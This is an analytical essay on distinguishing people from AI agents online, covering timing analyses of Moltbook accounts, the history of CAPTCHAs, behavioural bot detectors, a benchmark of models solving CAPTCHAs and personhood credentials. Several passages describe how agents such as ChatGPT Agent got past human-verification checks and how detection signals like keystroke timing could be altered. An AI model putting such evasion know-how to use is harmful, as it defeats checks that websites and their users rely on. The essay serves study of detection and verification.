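Li therefore relied mainly on an unplanned shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's access key, so each owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Li reports that the shutdown lasted 44 hours. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that people who were directing their agents came back first, while agents running on their own had to wait for their owners to notice.

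This method mostly measures how attentive the owners were. An enthusiast who watches an agent all day without interfering would reconnect it at once, while someone who dictates a post every few days might not notice the shutdown. Attentive owners are probably more likely to interfere, so the result is some evidence about puppeteering, but Li can't tell how strong it is.

Li's baseline for this comparison, 36.9%, is also out of date. It is close to the share of irregular accounts in the paper's earlier version, 36.8%, but that share is 54.8% in the final version. The early returners would still stand out against 54.8%, though by much less.

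More seriously, the shutdown may itself have made the returning accounts look irregular. An agent with 29 gaps of exactly four hours and one 44-hour gap during the shutdown would have an average gap of 5.3 hours and a standard deviation of 7.2, giving a coefficient of about 1.35. Li reports removing only gaps shorter than a second. If the long gap stayed in the data, this agent would count as human-influenced because of the shutdown. The overall figure also includes accounts that posted only before or only after the shutdown, which would not have this gap.

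Li's results for shorter periods fit this suspicion. Between 3 and 6 February, just after the restart, 47.9% of the accounts that could be classified were regular, about three times the share for the full two weeks. Short periods also favour accounts that post often, so the absence of the gap may not explain the whole difference. Li says the share was high because agents on a heartbeat needed no manual reconnection and resumed before their owners did. This contradicts the explanation for the 87.7%, which assumes that those same agents had to wait for their owners.

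Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The start and end times in Li's description of the data are 68 hours apart, but Zerhoudi and colleagues, using their own copy of the site's records, found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February, when Moltbook was supposedly offline. Someone with the complete posting times could repeat the analysis without the long gap and settle at least that part of the question.

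### Automated is not the same as autonomous

Posting times are much better at showing that an account is automated than that it acts on its own. Gaps of a hundredth of a second between posts rule out a person typing, just as a fast enough reply rules out a distant sender. No comparable limit applies to autonomy, because an agent acting on its own can post at any interval its software allows.

An automated account can also be carrying out a person's plan. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. These made up 32% of the comments in Li's initial data. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li infers that one person was running all four with a script, although their comments varied more than usual, which might suggest several operators. In either case, some of the most mechanical timing on the site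 probably came from a human campaign.

Li acknowledges that an operator could make an agent look autonomous by prompting it at regular intervals. An owner may do much the same without meaning to deceive anyone. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A timer prompted each agent to check the site and take part roughly every 25 minutes, or about 400 times in all. The researchers also wrote the files that set the agents' personalities. One agent, told to speak rarely but with certainty, averaged 9 words per message, while another, told to explain things, averaged 261.

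Nobody dictated those messages, but people had decided when the agents would run and what sort of character each would have. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as closer to a "programmable persona" than to an independent actor, and says some owners give their agents much more freedom than others. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) presents case studies of three Moltbook agents whose machine signatures "rule out human puppeteering". Such signatures can rule out a person typing each post, but they can't show how much of an agent's behaviour its owner specified in advance.

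Some researchers have avoided the problem by making narrower claims. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) says that its researchers did not check whether every account was non-human, and limits its findings to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

A proper test of Li's method would need agents whose human involvement is known. Researchers could run several dozen agents on Moltbook, leave half alone and have people prompt the others at times the people choose, then see whether the coefficient separates the two groups. Li recommends controlled experiments of this kind. Wilson and colleagues already had thirteen suitable agents, but they compared the length, style and topics of the messages rather than the time between them.

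## Can a time limit still show that the other party is human?

Moltbook has to keep out people who pose as agents, but most websites have long had the opposite problem. In 1997 spammers were using programs to submit pages to the search engine AltaVista and raise the pages' rankings. Andrei Broder's team there began showing visitors an image of distorted text and asking them to retype it. According to a history of such tests from Rutgers, people could read the text easily, but the recognition software of the day couldn't.

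In 2000, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University generalized this trick and named it CAPTCHA. They bet that a website could rely on a problem AI researchers hadn't solved, much as encryption relies on nobody knowing a fast way to factor large numbers. Reading distorted text didn't stay hard for nearly as long as factoring has, partly because software that can read bad print is a useful product.

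Luis von Ahn, one of the four, launched reCAPTCHA in 2007 to help digitize old books and newspapers. It showed each visitor two words, one with a known answer and one that scanning software had failed to read. When several people agreed on the unknown word, their answer went into the digital copy. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, and by 2014 its own software could read the puzzles with 99.8% accuracy.

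Websites then switched to photographs and asked visitors to pick out the buses or traffic lights. In 2024 a team at ETH Zürich took a publicly available object-recognition model, trained it further for the task, and solved Google's version every time.

Speed hardly mattered in these tests, since a person could take a minute to read the letters. Even before machines could read them, a correct answer showed only that some person had read them. Spammers could relay the puzzles to low-paid workers and return their answers.

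### Watching the mouse

In 2014 Google replaced most of its puzzles with a box labelled "I'm not a robot". Google's server checks the visitor's cookies and network address, how smoothly the mouse moves and when the clicks come, and it shows a puzzle only if these look suspicious. Ticking the box is not itself evidence that the visitor is human. A version released in 2018 has no box and gives every visitor a score between 0 and 1.

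In July 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent clicked through a similar check, Cloudflare's "Verify you are human". Rutgers attributes this to the agent moving the cursor, clicking and waiting as a human would. Later measurements cast doubt on that explanation. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum on a test website. All seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, made the pointer jump straight to whatever they clicked. But *Whose Agent Are You?* recorded pointer movement from ChatGPT's agent and others that work from screenshots, so the result may depend on the agent's version or on how researchers measure movement. Either way, Cloudflare's check may have put more weight on other signals, such as the browser.

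The agents' typing gave them away too. Three of them pasted their text in. Browser Use, an open-source agent, pressed a key about every 15.5 milliseconds, which is roughly 770 words per minute, while the students typed far more slowly and irregularly. A classifier that used only behaviour told the seven agents and the students apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.999. On a kind of task missing from its training data, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding details of the browser, such as its fonts and screen size, brought the score back above 0.93. (These scores also count mix-ups between one agent and another, so they may understate how well the classifier recognises people.)

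Such differences are unlikely to last. Browser Use's published code sets an 18-millisecond wait between keystrokes, which a developer can change. Wang and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents become more sophisticated.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that can answer only "human" or "bot". Three of them classed 30% to 39% of agent sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third possible answer, the detectors caught every agent, and still did after the researchers made the pointer movements look more human. But the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent was doing tasks such as filling in forms and reading Wikipedia, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart.

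Choudhary and colleagues attribute the signal to Playwright, a program that many agents use to operate a browser. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. The detectors were therefore recognising Playwright, and an agent that operated the browser another way might not produce the same signal.

In Xu and Li's shopping experiment, adding counts of activity, such as movements and scrolls, raised the four classifiers' scores by 16 to 24 percentage points. Timing, which was added last, raised them by only 6 to 8 points.

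Companies are still investing in behavioural scoring. On 13 July 2026 Cloudflare released Precursor, which continues to monitor visitors after they pass the entrance check. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) explains that the tool can update a visitor's score and withdraw an earlier pass as behaviour changes. Its signals include mouse movements and keyboard timing, according to InfoQ (2026). This at least addresses cases where a visitor passes a test and then lets a program take over, provided that the program behaves differently from the visitor.

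### Ten kinds of puzzle

In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues published *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), a benchmark of how well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs. Its ten families of puzzles include typing out distorted text, sliding a piece into a gap, clicking icons in a given order and putting a scrambled picture back together.

Each model attempted all ten families, first on a clean page and then on pages with distracting content. Five families also had harder versions. For eight of the ten families, the server also checked how the agent had reached its answer. For example, a dragged piece had to move without sudden jumps, and clicks couldn't all land at too similar a distance from the centres of their targets. The table gives the average success rates.

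| Model | Clean page | Distracting page | Harder puzzles | With process checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 6% | 5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20% | 21% | 10% | 3% |
| GLM-5V | 16% | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen-Max | 9% | 9% | 0% | 3% |

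Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer stops the leading models. Four of the eight models tested transcribed it perfectly. On a clean page, the hardest task was clicking icons in order, with an average success rate of 21%, followed by restoring a scrambled picture, at 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.5% on the pictures but only 55.5% on the icons and 63% on a board game that requires five pieces in a row. The agents often recognised the right target but clicked slightly off it, or lost track of what they had already selected.

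The process checks changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 put the sliding piece in the right place 98% of the time on a clean page but passed only 10% of the time when the server also examined the drag. As with Playwright's missing mouse movements, the check may have detected how the model's software operates a mouse more than any limit on what the model can work out.

Some of the numbers look noisy. GPT-5.4's success rate on the slider rose from 68.5% to 100% when the page became more distracting, though the distractions are unlikely to have helped. Song and colleagues also didn't test any people, so their results don't show how many honest visitors the process checks would reject.

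These scores are out of date. Companies have released stronger models since June, but no one appears to have published HLL results for them. The scores are also weak evidence about deadlines, because each agent had up to 20 minutes per puzzle.

### The Human Challenge Oracle

Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, do rely on a deadline. Their proposal, published in January 2026, is aimed at people who run many fake accounts. A CAPTCHA at sign-up costs such a person a few seconds per account, once. Under the new scheme every account would have to keep solving fresh challenges for as long as it stayed active. Time is divided into windows, such as an hour or a day, and an account counts as active in a window only if it solves at least one challenge. The scheme has four conditions:

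- A person solves a challenge within the time threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ, while any feasible automated solver does so with probability at most ε.
- Each challenge belongs to one account and one window, so its answer is useless for any other.
- The server rejects every answer that arrives after τ, which prevents anyone from stockpiling answers.
- One person can solve at most r challenges per window.

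If all four hold, m people can keep at most s accounts active, where

s ≤ m · r

Someone who wants twice as many fake accounts therefore needs twice as many people in every time window. This holds even if they pay strangers to solve the challenges, because the strangers' time is also limited. The scheme makes fake accounts expensive, but it doesn't show that an account's owner solved the challenges.

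The expense depends on r, which Maleki and colleagues treat as a small constant. In their experiment, people averaged 14.5 seconds on the slowest kind of challenge. At that rate, if a window lasts a day and accounts can request their challenges at any time, one person working for eight hours can keep nearly 2,000 accounts active. To bring r close to 1, the server would have to challenge every account at the same moment, including those whose owners are asleep.

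The proof also dismisses automated solvers as negligible, which is true only if ε is tiny. Suppose a program succeeds 12% of the time, as the tested models did on one kind of challenge. It will keep about 120 of 1,000 accounts active without any human help. If the server offers each account five challenges per window and one success is enough, the share rises to

1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

assuming that the attempts are independent.

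### Does any task qualify?

A time limit can show that the other party is human only if machines fail where people succeed. Maleki and colleagues call this an assumption, comparable to the assumption that factoring is hard, and they tested it with 30 people and some unnamed publicly available models.

| Task | People | Average time | Models | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a distorted image | 92% | 6.2 s | 12% | 18.4 s |
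| Short reasoning problem | 85% | 11.8 s | 18% | 22.1 s |
| Reading a phrase aloud | 100% | 8.1 s | about 0% | – |
| Following moving targets | 95% | 14.5 s | about 0% | – |

Much of this large gap may come from the set-up. The models were vision-language models, which take in images and text and usually answer in text, so they may have scored zero on reading aloud only because they had no speech output. Maleki and colleagues accept that synthetic speech could defeat this kind of challenge and recommend rotating between several kinds. Many of the other failures were due to slowness, which is easy to fix. The models in Xu and Li's reading experiment typically answered within seconds, although the questions didn't involve images.

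Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. They found that agents could solve existing logic puzzles 80% to 100% of the time, then designed 27 new kinds around things agents do badly, such as counting holes in a shape or recognising an object only from its motion. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles in an average of 31 seconds. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9% and cost $3,122 to run. Some models spent 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle.

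A deadline of a minute or two would hardly have been needed to stop those agents. But Liu and colleagues had kept only the kinds of puzzle on which another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 30% in a trial, so it is unsurprising that similar models also scored low. The models also date from late 2025. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 3% overall but already solved 60% of the ordinary jigsaws, which suggests that models will learn to solve the puzzles one kind at a time.

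The condition also covers any feasible automated solver, but both studies tested only general-purpose models. A team at ETH Zürich solved Google's photo challenges with a model trained only for that task. So no published task has been shown to meet the condition against the solvers available in December 2026. Liu and colleagues' puzzles came close a year ago, but a website that used them would need to test them against each new model.

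### A machine can wait

Deadlines have a further drawback when the aim is to admit people. Let T_human be the shortest time in which a person could solve a challenge and T_agent the shortest time in which any machine could. A correct answer after t seconds is evidence of a person only if

T_human ≤ t < T_agent

Machines couldn't solve early CAPTCHAs at all, so T_agent was effectively infinite and people could take as long as they liked. As machines improve, T_agent falls and the website has to shorten the time limit τ to stay below it. That shuts out the slowest people first, including many with poor eyesight or unsteady hands. Once T_agent drops below T_human, no response time can indicate that the respondent is human. A very fast answer still rules out a person working alone, which is why reverse CAPTCHAs can use a deadline.

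A website could instead check for human slowness, and some do look for forms filled in too quickly. This catches carelessly written programs, but a program that finishes early can wait before submitting. Rutgers notes that bots rarely reproduce the irregularity of human timing. That is a fair description of most bots so far, but it is a weak basis for a test because timing is so easy to alter.

### Proof of personhood

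The main alternative drops the test altogether and relies on a credential. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has enrolled only once, without revealing which person. Suppose a website collects reviews of repair shops and wants no more than one review of each shop from anyone. In a typical design:

1. An issuer checks, in person or with a biometric scan, that the applicant is a living human who hasn't enrolled before.
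2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When the applicant visits the review site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics that convinces the site that the phone holds a certified secret but reveals nothing else about it.
4. The phone also sends a pseudonym, calculated by hashing the secret together with the site's name. The same person always has the same pseudonym on this site and an unrelated one everywhere else.

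The site can therefore refuse a second review of the same shop without learning who wrote the first, and two sites can't compare pseudonyms to track someone. The proof doesn't depend on response times, so faster models don't weaken it.

The first step is the difficult one. To stop people from enrolling twice, the issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled, and small error rates add up. With ten million people enrolled and one false match per billion comparisons, the issuer would reject about 1% of new applicants as duplicates, so it needs a very distinctive measurement. Tools for Humanity, a company founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses a device called the Orb to scan people's irises and stores the resulting identifier as a token on the Worldcoin blockchain. People can't change a stolen iris pattern as they could a password, and Rutgers also lists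 surveillance and pressure to enrol among the concerns.

Other systems rely on people vouching for one another or on ceremonies that everyone attends at once. Maleki and colleagues name Worldcoin, BrightID and Gitcoin Passport as existing examples. A site that required any one of them would exclude everyone who hadn't enrolled, including people who live far from a scanner or don't want their eyes scanned. Cloudflare's decision to launch a new behavioural scorer in July 2026 suggests that websites can't yet count on visitors having such a credential.

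Even a perfect issuer can check for a person only at enrolment. Afterwards the holder can unlock the phone and let an agent log in and write reviews, and the site would still see a valid proof and the right pseudonym. The credential does limit abuse, because one person's agent gets one account instead of a thousand. That may be enough for counting votes or handing out free trials, but not for a dating site whose members want to know whether a person is typing.

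Asking the holder for a fresh iris scan or a solved puzzle every hour would show that a person was available each time, but an AI agent could do the typing in between.
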